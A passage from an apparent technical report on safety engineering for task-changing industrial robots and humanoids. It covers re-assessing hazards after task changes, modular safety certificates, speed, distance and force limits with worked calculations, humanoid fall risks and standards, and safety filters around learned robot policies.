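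Suppose the example robot has a complete assessment for sorting 0.5 kg plastic parts, and its owner now wants it to load 5 kg castings into a machine. The arm and the safety controller stay the same, but the robot gets a stronger gripper. The table shows the main hazards and how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

| Hazard | Effect of the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock from the robot | Unchanged | Reuse the manufacturer's electrical tests |
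| Safety controller fails to order a stop | Unchanged | Reuse its failure-rate calculation |
| Arm strikes a worker | Altered: it needs 30 cm to stop instead of 15 | Reuse the tests of the scanner itself, but measure stopping again and recalculate its protective zone |
| Robot drops its load | Altered: ten times the weight | Test the new gripper, including after a power failure |
| Robot tips over | Altered: more weight at arm's length | Reuse the dimensions and weight of the base, but recalculate stability |
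| Casting traps a hand against the machine | New | None |
| Casting has sharp edges | New | None |
| Machine starts while somebody clears a jam inside | New | Use the machine manufacturer's documents, but test the two machines together |

The dropped load shows how a changed hazard can invalidate old evidence without anybody noticing. A falling plastic part might bruise a foot. If workers are often nearby but can usually step back, the risk graph gives level b for the function that keeps the gripper closed. A 5 kg casting could crush the foot permanently. This changes only the severity rating, but it raises the required level from b to d. Even if the owner had kept the old gripper and it was strong enough, a calculation showing that it met level b would still be correct but no longer sufficient.

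To account for the longer stopping distance, the integrator can move the machine to a place where nobody walks, which removes most of the exposure. They can also slow the arm or enlarge the zone in which the scanner stops it. A larger zone causes more stops, however, and workers annoyed by them may try to defeat the scanner. Under IFA's criteria for adequate risk reduction, a protective measure should not create new hazards or make the machine harder to use.

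Finally, the integrator validates the changed application by measuring the stopping distance with a real casting at full reach, among other tests. This takes hours or days of skilled work, which a factory can accept once a year but not before every shift.

### How large the burden is

Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) calls risk assessment a "critical bottleneck". The German research institute surveyed and interviewed 203 people across Europe in winter 2024, including robot users, integrators and manufacturers. Of those who answered the question on risk assessment challenges, 72% agreed that data and tools were deficient, 66% had trouble reconciling safety with performance goals, and 60% cited the shortage or cost of experts. Interviewees also said that safety compliance for robots without fences can take over 20% of the engineering effort in large companies.

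Only 50 people answered the question on challenges, so even with a perfectly random sample, the 72% could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Fraunhofer IPA does not report how it chose participants or how many declined, and more than half of them worked for companies with over 1,000 employees. It also asked participants what the challenges were, which invites them to name some. The 20% figure comes from interviews and covers the work of getting an application running, not the work of changing its task later.

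The study is decent evidence that many European practitioners, mostly in large firms, find risk assessment slow and poorly supported by tools. It cannot show how common the problem is across industry, and it did not compare flexible robots with fixed ones. Risk assessment is probably a heavier burden for flexible robots because it has to be repeated more often.

### Assessing a whole family of tasks at once

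The simplest way to avoid repeating the assessment is to do it once for the most hazardous task the robot will be given. The integrator might assess the example robot for any load up to 5 kg, at named workstations, with a list of approved grippers, and exclude hot objects and handovers to people. Before a new task, the integrator then only needs to confirm that it falls within these limits. The law already encourages manufacturers to set such limits, because the instructions for use must state the essential characteristics of the tools that may be fitted and the conditions in which the machine stays stable.

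Springer Professional describes a related idea from SmartFactoryKL, a German demonstration plant made of interchangeable modules. Its partners wanted to certify the plant's variants in advance, so that they would need only a quick conformity check after a conversion. But six grippers, ten workpieces and four workstations already make 240 combinations, so an assessor looks for a worst case instead of testing each one.

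One task is rarely the worst for every hazard. The heaviest load gives the longest stopping distance, but ISO's hot bolt is more dangerous than the much larger box of tissues. The assessor has to find the worst task for each hazard and then protect against all of them together, which makes the robot slow. If it must always stop within 15 cm, even when carrying a casting, it can move at only about 0.7 m/s, so each stretch it used to cover at 1 m/s takes about 40% longer, even when it is sorting light plastic parts.

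An integrator can recover some of that speed by defining two families, with a fast setting for plastic parts and a slow one for castings. If the learned policy makes the arm pick up a casting while the fast setting is active, the arm will overrun its safe distance, so selecting the setting becomes a safety function and needs a performance level. A load sensor in the wrist could select the setting if it is dependable enough.

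This is still the most practical method for a factory today because it uses the ordinary procedure and needs no new technology. It fails when somebody gives the robot a task outside the family and nobody notices.

### Matching safety certificates when modules come together

Another approach divides the assessment among the modules. A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is a machine-readable statement that a module guarantees certain safety properties as long as other modules or the surroundings meet certain demands. According to *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), safety experts or authorised bodies issue a ConSert, like an ordinary certificate, after a strict manual check of the safety argument. When somebody assembles the modules, software compares the demands of each with the guarantees of the others. If all the demands are met, the combination has a valid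 certificate.

For the example robot, the arm's certificate might guarantee that it stops from 1 m/s within 15 cm with a load of at most 0.5 kg, and within 30 cm with a load of at most 5 kg. In this workplace, the robot must stop within 15 cm. The guarantee meets that limit for plastic parts but not for a casting, so the software keeps the robot from starting with a casting unless the certificate also guarantees a stop within 15 cm from a lower speed. Some conditions, such as the weight in the gripper, depend on the state of the robot at that moment. For these, *WAP* (2021), a paper on digital records of dependability, includes "runtime evidences", which are checks that the system runs while it is working.

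The idea fits flexible production well, and researchers have developed it for that purpose. Fraunhofer IESE's *A Worked Example* applies it to a robot that picks items from a bin while a person brings and collects boxes, in a factory that regularly changes its setup. Hillen, Huck and Laxman extend it to the whole safety engineering process, also with a worked example. These examples show that the method can be carried out, but they do not measure how much time it saves or how many hazards it misses.

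The main worry is missed hazards, because the software can match only what somebody wrote down, and some hazards arise only from a combination of elements. For example, a casting can trap a hand against the machine only when the robot, the casting and the machine are together. Unless an expert foresaw that combination, every certificate can match while the hazard remains. Suppliers also have to agree on what their terms mean, such as whether "stopping distance" includes the time the scanner takes to react. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* therefore adds a stage of domain engineering at the start of the usual safety process. Nobody can yet write a strong guarantee for a learned policy, so the guarantees have to come from the safety controller and the hardware around it.

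A person remains legally responsible in any case. *Dynamic Safety Certification* (Möhrle, 2020) proposes a similar system of modular safety arguments for a factory that rearranges itself for each product. It aims to automate only part of the certification, because the law makes the health and safety engineer responsible for it.

*Which Configuration Can Do the Job* (2026) tests a method for a related problem, issuing certificates for modular robots that split apart and merge. These certificates predict whether a new configuration can do a job, so they are not safety certificates in the standards' sense. About ten of 1,050 test episodes (0.95%) contained an unsafe commitment, far below the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance. On hard cases, the method certified 95.3% of capable configurations and 0.21% of incapable ones, compared with 84.7% and 3.22% for an earlier method, CapXfer.

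The trial also tested the shortcut of copying the certificate of the robot that a module came from. A copied certificate does not show whether the module is weak, so the rule could stay safe only by certifying almost nothing. A factory would have the same problem if it moved a worn gripper to another robot along with its original paperwork. The results are impressive for predicting capability, but an unsafe commitment in one episode out of a hundred would be far too many for a function that protects people.

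### Finding hazards automatically

If the factory has a digital model of the robot and its surroundings, software can do part of the search for hazards. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) reviews several methods. An expert system applies rules that link the modelled processes, products and equipment to known hazards, for instance that a heavy part above a walkway could fall on somebody. Formal verification describes the system in a logical language and checks whether any sequence of events violates a safety property. The paper itself proposes placing simulated people in the workplace and having them search for behaviour that leads to a hazard. This can reveal problems that an assessor would miss by considering only workers who follow the procedure.

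When the castings arrive, the owner would enter their weight and shape, add the loading machine and run the analysis again. This could take minutes, and the software would check the fortieth change as thoroughly as the first. It would probably find the trapped-hand hazard, but it would miss the oil left on the castings by the previous process unless somebody had added it to the model. It could also miss hazards if somebody moved a table on the factory floor without moving it in the model. A rule base is further limited to the kinds of hazard its authors thought of.

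Generative AI could help engineers find more hazards. Fraunhofer IKS's *Automated Safety Verification for Industrial Robots* presents tools that help engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements and plan tests, but it describes human expertise as "indispensable". It gives no figures on how many hazards the tools miss, which is what a buyer most needs to know. An incomplete list that looks thorough may be worse than no list, because the engineer stops looking for other hazards.

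In the Fraunhofer IPA survey, 73% wanted software that identifies hazards from 3D models, and 55% of those asked believed that smart tools could halve the engineering effort of risk assessment. These are expectations, though, and an AI research centre funded the study. For now, it is sensible to have software suggest hazards and a qualified person decide which are real and what is missing.

### Recalculating risk while the robot works

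Assessors ordinarily have to assume that a worker may be close to the arm at any time. Dynamic risk assessment instead estimates the risk continuously from sensor data, so the robot could move fast in an empty room and slowly beside a person. Researchers are developing the methods and data for this. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) presents a hazard analysis method, and *LiHRA* (2025) supplies a dataset of laser-scanner recordings for developing automatic risk monitors.

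The most rigorous work concerns the decision that follows the estimate. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proofs apply to the program that actually runs, so there is no separate implementation that could introduce errors. They show that the monitor never lets the robot continue in a state the policy classes as unsafe, and that it intervenes no more than necessary. The researchers demonstrated the monitor in a case study of collaborative assembly but have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

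Those guarantees hold only if the monitor has a correct description of the situation. If the camera misses a worker, or the system records the casting as a plastic part, the monitor's proof will lead to the wrong action. LeanSafeHRC leaves numerical and uncertain risk estimates, which real sensors would require, to future work.

The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on how the robot uses it. If a fixed assessment has already shown that 0.7 m/s is safe, and the monitor only slows the arm further, an error can do little harm beyond wasting time. If the owner uses a low estimate to let the arm go faster than 0.7 m/s, the worker's safety depends on that estimate. Producing it is then a safety function with a required performance level, and in the EU it may need an outside assessor if it relies on machine learning. Allowing higher speeds brings most of the productivity gain and nearly all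 of the difficulty.

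## Limits on speed, distance and force that hold for every task

A speed limit in the safety controller applies whether the robot is running a taught program, following a typed instruction or using a policy with new weights, but the limit has to suit the tool, the load and the surroundings.

A robot can share space with people in two main ways. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops so that no one can touch it while it is moving. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision stays below the threshold of pain. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, gave detailed rules for both. In 2025, ISO moved most of these rules into ISO 10218-2. Anyone who claims to follow that standard must comply with its annex on separation distance, but its annex on contact limits is only guidance.

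### Keeping a safe distance

The protective distance is the gap at which the robot must begin reacting to a person in order to stop before the person reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives it as the sum of the person's travel, the robot's travel before it brakes, its stopping distance and several allowances. The table applies this sum to the example robot, moving at 1 m/s towards a person walking at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily.

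| Part of the distance | 0.5 kg part | 5 kg casting |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.6) = 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | 1.72 m |

The casting adds 63 cm to the protective distance, and 48 cm of this is the extra distance the person walks because the arm takes longer to stop. Slowing the arm to about 0.7 m/s restores the 15 cm stopping distance, but the stop still takes 0.42 seconds, so the protective distance is 1.26 m. To get back to 1.09 m, the arm has to slow to about 0.59 m/s. If the base is also driving towards the person, its speed adds to the arm's.

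The required distance between people and the robot depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to walk. For a small workspace, *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes that people approach at 0.8 m/s and the arm moves at 0.3 m/s. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the required distance is about 35 cm, but it would rise to about 53 cm if people approached at 1.6 m/s. A new task in which people walk faster near the robot can therefore make the old distance too short, even if the robot moves as before.

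The reach allowance covers how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it. The 0.2 m in the example assumes sensors that detect hands. A laser scanner near the floor detects legs, so its allowance has to cover an outstretched arm, which could add more than half a metre.

### Limiting the force of a collision

A worker who takes a tool from the gripper is well inside the protective distance, so under separation monitoring the robot could only hold the tool out and stand still. If the robot has to move during the handover, it needs power and force limiting.

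The arm must already be moving slowly when it touches somebody. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that stopping the arm after contact comes too late to reduce the first spike of force by much.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from the energy of the collision. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent soft tissue. The derivation has three steps:

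1. The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. The force on the person peaks at that moment.
2. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). The spring has stored this energy.
3. A spring compressed by a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed, v = F/√(μk).

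The quantity μ is the reduced mass. It is smaller than the lighter of the two masses because a body part that can move away absorbs less energy. If the body part cannot move, μ equals the robot's full mass.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that ISO/TS 15066 derives its speed limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not rebound. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary because the peak force occurs before any rebound.

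The force limits come partly from tests at the University of Mainz, which measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force it allows for sustained contact. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as a sustained force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. A brief collision with the chest may therefore reach 280 N.

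The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. The example robot has an effective mass of 10.5 kg with a plastic part and 15 kg with a casting, which gives reduced masses of 8.3 and 10.9 kg. The table shows the resulting speed limits for brief contact with three body regions.

| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Speed with 0.5 kg part | Speed with 5 kg casting |
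|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 0.61 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 0.76 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Pelvis | 360 N | 25 N/mm | 0.79 m/s | 0.69 m/s |

The abdomen has a lower force limit than the chest but, because it is softer, a higher speed limit. All these speeds are relative to the person, so somebody who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds every limit in the table, and the robot cannot prevent it.

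The limits are much lower where the arm could trap a person, for instance against the machine that takes the castings. The specification's calculation then uses the lower force limit but still allows for the body to recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body as immovable, which lowers the chest limit to 0.27 m/s with a plastic part and 0.23 m/s with a casting. *A General Safety Framework* describes a reduced-speed mode in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 in which any contact below 0.25 m/s is considered safe. That speed is slightly above the stricter limit for a casting. The assumption that any contact at that speed is safe matters more than the small excess, because pain begins well before injury.

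The estimate of the robot's mass is also rough. The mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and direction of movement. Zanella and colleagues report that the specification's simplified estimate is often too cautious but can miss hazards in some postures. A learned policy may use postures that the integrator did not test when measuring contact forces.

### Sharp tools and heavy loads

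ISO/TS 15066 limits both the total force on a body part and the pressure, which is the force divided by the contact area. The robot must keep to whichever limit it would reach first, which is the pressure limit when the contact area is small.

Zanella and colleagues note that the published force limits typically assume a contact area of 1 cm² or less, and that the permissible speed changes in proportion to the area. Suppose the limit for 1 cm² is 280 N, and the example robot gets a gripper with a corner that would touch the chest over only 0.25 cm². At the same pressure, the force limit falls to 70 N, and the speed limit with a plastic part falls from 0.61 to 0.15 m/s. Making the load ten times heavier lowered the speed limit only from 0.61 to 0.54 m/s, because most of the moving mass is in the arm and the speed depends on the square root of the reduced mass.

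Padding the corner spreads the force, which allows more speed until the robot reaches the separate limit on total force. In a similar example, *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), from the Australian state regulator SafeWork NSW, gives a custom tool with sharp edges and pinch points the highest severity rating, 3 out of 3. Redesigning and padding the tool lowers the severity to 1 and the overall risk score from 18 to 6.

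The blade of the cutter in the example has such a small contact area that the formula permits almost no speed. The owner could require a cover over the blade, or have the robot hold the blade end and offer the handle. But the safety controller cannot detect whether the cover is on or which end the gripper is holding, so a speed limit alone does not make this handover safe.

### What to measure again after a change

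Repeating a risk assessment also requires new measurements. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on verifying the settings of safety functions and the contact limits. The table shows which physical measurements the example robot needs after each change.

| Change | What to measure or check again |
|---|---|
| New path, same equipment | Stopping distance in the new postures, and places where the arm could trap somebody |
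| Heavier load | Stopping time and distance, contact force and the payload setting |
| New tool or differently shaped workpiece | Contact pressure, reach and the tool's reference point |
| New layout | Blind spots of the sensors, and which body parts the arm could hit or trap |
| New instruction | Nothing, if the path, tool, load and place are within limits already tested |
| New weights for the policy | Nothing, if the earlier tests covered the fastest movements and worst postures the safety controller allows |
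| New sensor or safety software | Reaction time, stops and speed limits |

The condition for new weights is easy to overlook. If the old policy always moved the robot slowly, the integrator may have measured the stopping distance only at low speeds. A new policy can move the robot at the full speed the safety controller permits, which the old measurement doesn't cover.

Reaction time needs particular care because the protective distance must cover how far both the person and the robot move during it. In the example, every extra 0.1 seconds adds 26 cm to that distance.

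An owner can avoid remeasuring by setting every limit for the worst case. The protective distance is then 1.72 m even when the robot is sorting plastic parts. A circle of that radius covers two and a half times as much floor as one of 1.09 m, so people trigger more stops.

### The cost in speed and how to recover some of it

Worst-case contact limits slow movements even more. At 0.54 m/s, a movement takes about 85% longer than at 1 m/s, and at the 0.23 m/s limit for a trapped chest it takes more than four times as long. Zanella and colleagues find that most industrial installations still assume the worst case, partly because systems that recognise body parts are immature and partly because small companies prefer simple, cheap solutions.

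*On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports that both methods often slow robots significantly and make the time for each work cycle hard to predict, because it depends on where people walk. It describes training neural networks to predict the slowdown from process data. The predictions help a factory plan its output but do not make the robot faster. A slow robot can still be worthwhile. Zanella and colleagues cite studies in which people working with robots completed cycles up to 50% faster than people working alone.

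A soft covering is one way to recover speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared measured collision forces with the specification's predictions. At some test positions, the specification's formula allowed 0.16 m/s for contact lasting more than half a second, and 0.32 m/s once the researchers took the skin's softness into account. A skin on the arm does not cushion a bare tool or a sharp casting, so the robot may have to slow down again when the task changes.

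Other methods use better sensing. Fraunhofer's PARU system projects a visible line of light around the robot and the part it is about to pick up. Two cameras monitor the line, and the robot slows or stops when somebody breaks it. The line moves with the robot, so the protected area does not have to cover everywhere the arm might go. PARU also detects fingers, which reduces the reach allowance. If a camera or projector fails, the whole system shuts off. Fraunhofer says no other system allows a smaller distance within the standards, but it gives no figures for the distance or the gain in output.

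*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a method that records where operators stand over time and calculates a zone size that balances the robot's speed against the required distance. A person reviews the proposed size as part of the risk assessment before anyone applies it. This review is particularly important for a robot that changes tasks often, because a record of where people stood during sorting may be useless once they start collecting castings.

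An owner can also combine the two basic methods. The example robot could carry a casting at 1 m/s while nobody is within 1.72 m, then slow to a contact limit as somebody approaches. This avoids slowing the robot unnecessarily. *A General Safety Framework* finds that most force-limiting methods slow the robot even when people are far away, because they assume contact is always possible.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

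Everything so far assumes that a stopped robot is safe. The example robot has a wide wheeled base, so it stays upright without power if its load is within the stability limits. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. ISO calls this "actively controlled stability", which it defines as needing active control to stay balanced, so that the robot may become unstable without power.

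A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 0 stop makes a walking humanoid fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a related problem with the company's humanoid, Digit, which fell whenever it lost communication with a safety controller outside the robot. Engineers later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling.

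A fall could do far more harm than a blow from an arm. The newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. A rigid column of that size, toppling from upright, would hit the floor with about 1,100 joules of energy, and its top would be moving at about 7 m/s. The 280 N chest limit corresponds to only 1.6 joules stored in the tissue. A real robot can bend its legs and lose some of the fall's energy on the way down, but no plausible reduction would bring it near the contact limits.

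A category 1 stop also depends on much of the equipment that might have failed. A fault in a leg motor, the battery or the balance software may make a controlled stop impossible. Balancing therefore becomes a safety function and needs a performance level, which is much harder to demonstrate for walking than for a switch that cuts power.

Changing the task makes the protective distance even harder to set, because a load held in front of the body changes how many steps the robot needs to stop. Digit 5 can carry up to 22.7 kg, about 18% of its own weight. Unless the maker can show that a fall is sufficiently unlikely, the protective distance also has to include the area the robot could fall into, which is at least as long as the robot is tall.

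### Standards for humanoids

No published ISO standard yet covers the safety of balancing industrial robots. The main project to develop one is ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft under consultation. It still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion around mid-2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

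Other standards do not fill the gap. ISO's draft for ordinary industrial mobile robots excludes those with actively controlled stability. ISS's *ISO/FDIS 18646-5* describes a standard for testing how well legged robots walk, but the standard's scope rules out using the tests to verify safety. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a September guide that reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids, all still unpublished. One of them, a new edition of ISO 13482 for service robots, had reached final approval.

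Even after ISO publishes 25785-1, changing a robot's task may take it outside the standard's scope. The draft excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal, and any use where the public has free access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so a humanoid could be outside the standard while someone steers it to record demonstrations and within it again afterwards. A separate Part 2 will cover tools, workpieces and workplaces, so it will matter more to owners who change these often.

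China is producing standards faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that regulators have approved six, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft standards system of August 2026 calls for at least 100 by 2028, including some on safety governance.

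Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that humanoids could leave their cages within 18 months, although the standards are far from ready. Until now, Agility has kept every Digit humanoid at customers' sites behind physical barriers. It designed Digit 5, which it plans to ship in 2027, for "cooperative safety", its term for working in the same space as people but at a safe distance. This is closer to separation monitoring than to force limiting, so it does not cover handing somebody a tool.

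According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 detects people with AI and new sensors, then stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Sitting is a sensible fallback because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes additional protection from FORT Robotics, including a hand-held stop control and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors.

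The person detector has replaced the barrier. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, when a learned detector that triggers a safety stop may need outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The company's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, but earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safely Digit 5 will work beside people.

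## Keeping a learned policy within safety limits

A fixed limit on speed or force applies all the time, so it must be set for the worst case. A safety filter instead checks each movement the learned policy proposes, and alters or blocks only those that would break a limit in the current situation. With such a filter, the example robot could swing a part away from a worker at 1 m/s and slow down only when the arm moves towards them.

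### A trusted component around an untrusted policy

In runtime assurance, a component much simpler than the policy sits between the policy and the motors and controls what the robot executes. Engineers focus their proofs on this component. The safety argument does not depend on how the policy behaves, so the policy can be large, opaque and frequently retrained.

One approach is to switch between controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks the learned controller and a verified safe controller takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. For a robot arm, the safe controller can simply brake along the current path and hold still, but the robot makes no progress on its task while the safe controller is active.

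Another form of filter leaves the policy in control of the robot but changes each command as little as safety allows. If the arm is approaching someone slightly too fast, the filter slows the arm. If the forearm is about to hit a glass, the filter changes the path to go around it.

As with fixed limits, a new instruction or new weights leave the safety argument intact, but a new load or layout may not.

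### Control barrier functions

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard mathematics for changing commands as little as possible. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds, and let u be the command. The method has three parts:

1. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0.
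2. The filter allows only commands for which dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. In other words, h may not fall faster than a rate proportional to its current value. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.)
3. At each control step, the filter finds the command u that minimises ½‖u − u_policy‖² while satisfying the condition in step 2. If the policy's own command satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

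Far inside the safe set, where h is large, the condition allows h to fall quickly. The limit tightens as the robot nears the boundary, where h is zero and cannot fall any further, so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out, h becomes negative and the same condition forces it to rise again. For most robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, which makes the optimisation a quadratic program solvable in milliseconds.

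A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if, in every state the robot may reach, some permitted command satisfies the condition. Distance alone does not meet this requirement. Suppose a worker must always be at least 0.5 m from the arm, and the engineer chooses h = distance − 0.5 m. An arm moving toward the worker at 1 m/s could then be 0.51 m away and still count as safe, although no command could stop it in time.

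### A filter for the example robot

The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance as well. If the arm approaches a stationary worker at speed v from distance d and can brake at a, the function becomes:

h = d − 0.5 m − v²/(2a)

Let u be the arm's acceleration towards the worker. The distance shrinks at rate v, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh and rearranging gives a ceiling on the acceleration:

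u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

In one dimension, the optimisation outputs the lower of the policy's acceleration and the ceiling. With a 0.5 kg part, the arm can brake at 3.3 m/s². If it is 1 m away and moving at 1 m/s, h is 1 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 m. With γ = 2 per second, the ceiling is about −1 m/s², so if the policy commands a constant speed, the filter applies gentle braking instead. At h = 0, the ceiling is −a, which means full braking.

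Now the robot picks up a 5 kg casting, and its braking deceleration falls to 1.7 m/s², but the filter still uses 3.3 m/s². The table shows how close the arm gets if the policy keeps driving it towards the worker at 1 m/s. The calculation ignores reaction time.

| Rule in the filter | Distance at which the arm starts to slow | Closest approach with a 0.5 kg part | Closest approach with a 5 kg casting |
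|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking once h reaches 0 | 0.65 m | 0.50 m | 0.36 m |
| γ = 10 per second | 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 0.42 m |
| γ = 2 per second | 1.15 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |

Under the first rule, the filter calculates h = 0 at 0.65 m, but the true value with the casting is −0.14 m, so the arm ends up 14 cm too close. The filter's proof is still valid, but it assumes that the arm brakes at 3.3 m/s².

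With γ = 2, the arm keeps its distance only because the filter starts braking early and never requires more than about 1.2 m/s² of deceleration. This leaves a braking reserve, though nobody designed it for castings. Raising γ to 10 to avoid slowing the robot unnecessarily would remove the reserve, and tests with plastic parts would not reveal the problem.

With the correct value of a, the boundary for full braking at 1 m/s moves out to 0.79 m. Using this value for every load is safe but, like any worst-case limit, slows the robot.

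### Calculating when the backup must take over

The example has a simple formula because the arm moves along a line. For more complicated movements, engineers use reachability analysis, which computes which states a system can reach. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) defines the dangerous region as the states from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance can cause a failure within a given time. The backup has to take over before the robot enters that region.

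To find the region, the analysis gives every state a value V, the smallest safety margin the robot will have in future if it acts as well as possible from now on. Without disturbances, and in discrete time steps, V satisfies this equation:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(next state after action a) }

Here h is the current margin, such as d − 0.5 m, and a is an action rather than the braking rate. The value V is the smaller of the current margin and the best value available at the next step. In the one-dimensional example, the best action is full braking, which gives the same function as before, V = d − 0.5 m − v²/(2a), where a is again the braking rate.

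V is hard to calculate for a whole robot. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with 50 points per variable would have about 6 × 10²³ points. Researchers therefore either train a neural network to approximate V, which gives up the guarantee, or check only one known backup manoeuvre at a time.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing the latter. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates one more step of the policy followed by the backup. If the robot stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe, the filter allows the step. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the example arm travels 5 cm before the next check, so with a plastic part the backup has to take over at about 0.70 m instead of 0.65 m. A related method, gatekeeper, looks for the latest time at which the backup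 could still take over, so it interrupts the policy no more often than model predictive shielding does. Kim and colleagues point out that all these filters assess safety from the backup's path, so they can interrupt a policy that would have been safe on its own.

### Results in simulation

Many recent tests use SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the way. *VLSA* (2025) describes an early filter for vision-language-action models that protects only the gripper. The filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% for π0.5 when the model could both move and rotate the gripper.

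*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks an obstacle that moves at 5 cm/s. Li's filter uses a learned approximation of V to correct the walking commands of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid as it passes up to two bins.

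| Simulated test | Collisions, without → with filter | Task finished | Task finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, cluttered table | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Agarwal, moving obstacle | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Li, walking past bins, camera and laser scanner | 49% → 18% | Not reported | 55% → 79% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests use different criteria for a collision. In Agarwal, any disturbance that shifts the obstacle by more than 1 mm counts as a collision. Counting only episodes with recorded contact between robot and obstacle lowers the collision rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

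Filters can raise average task success because a collision often ruins the task, but they can also prevent the robot from finishing some tasks. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests with different target objects, the success rate fell from 49.5% to 39.0% with a filter. Many failures occurred when the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but did not finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

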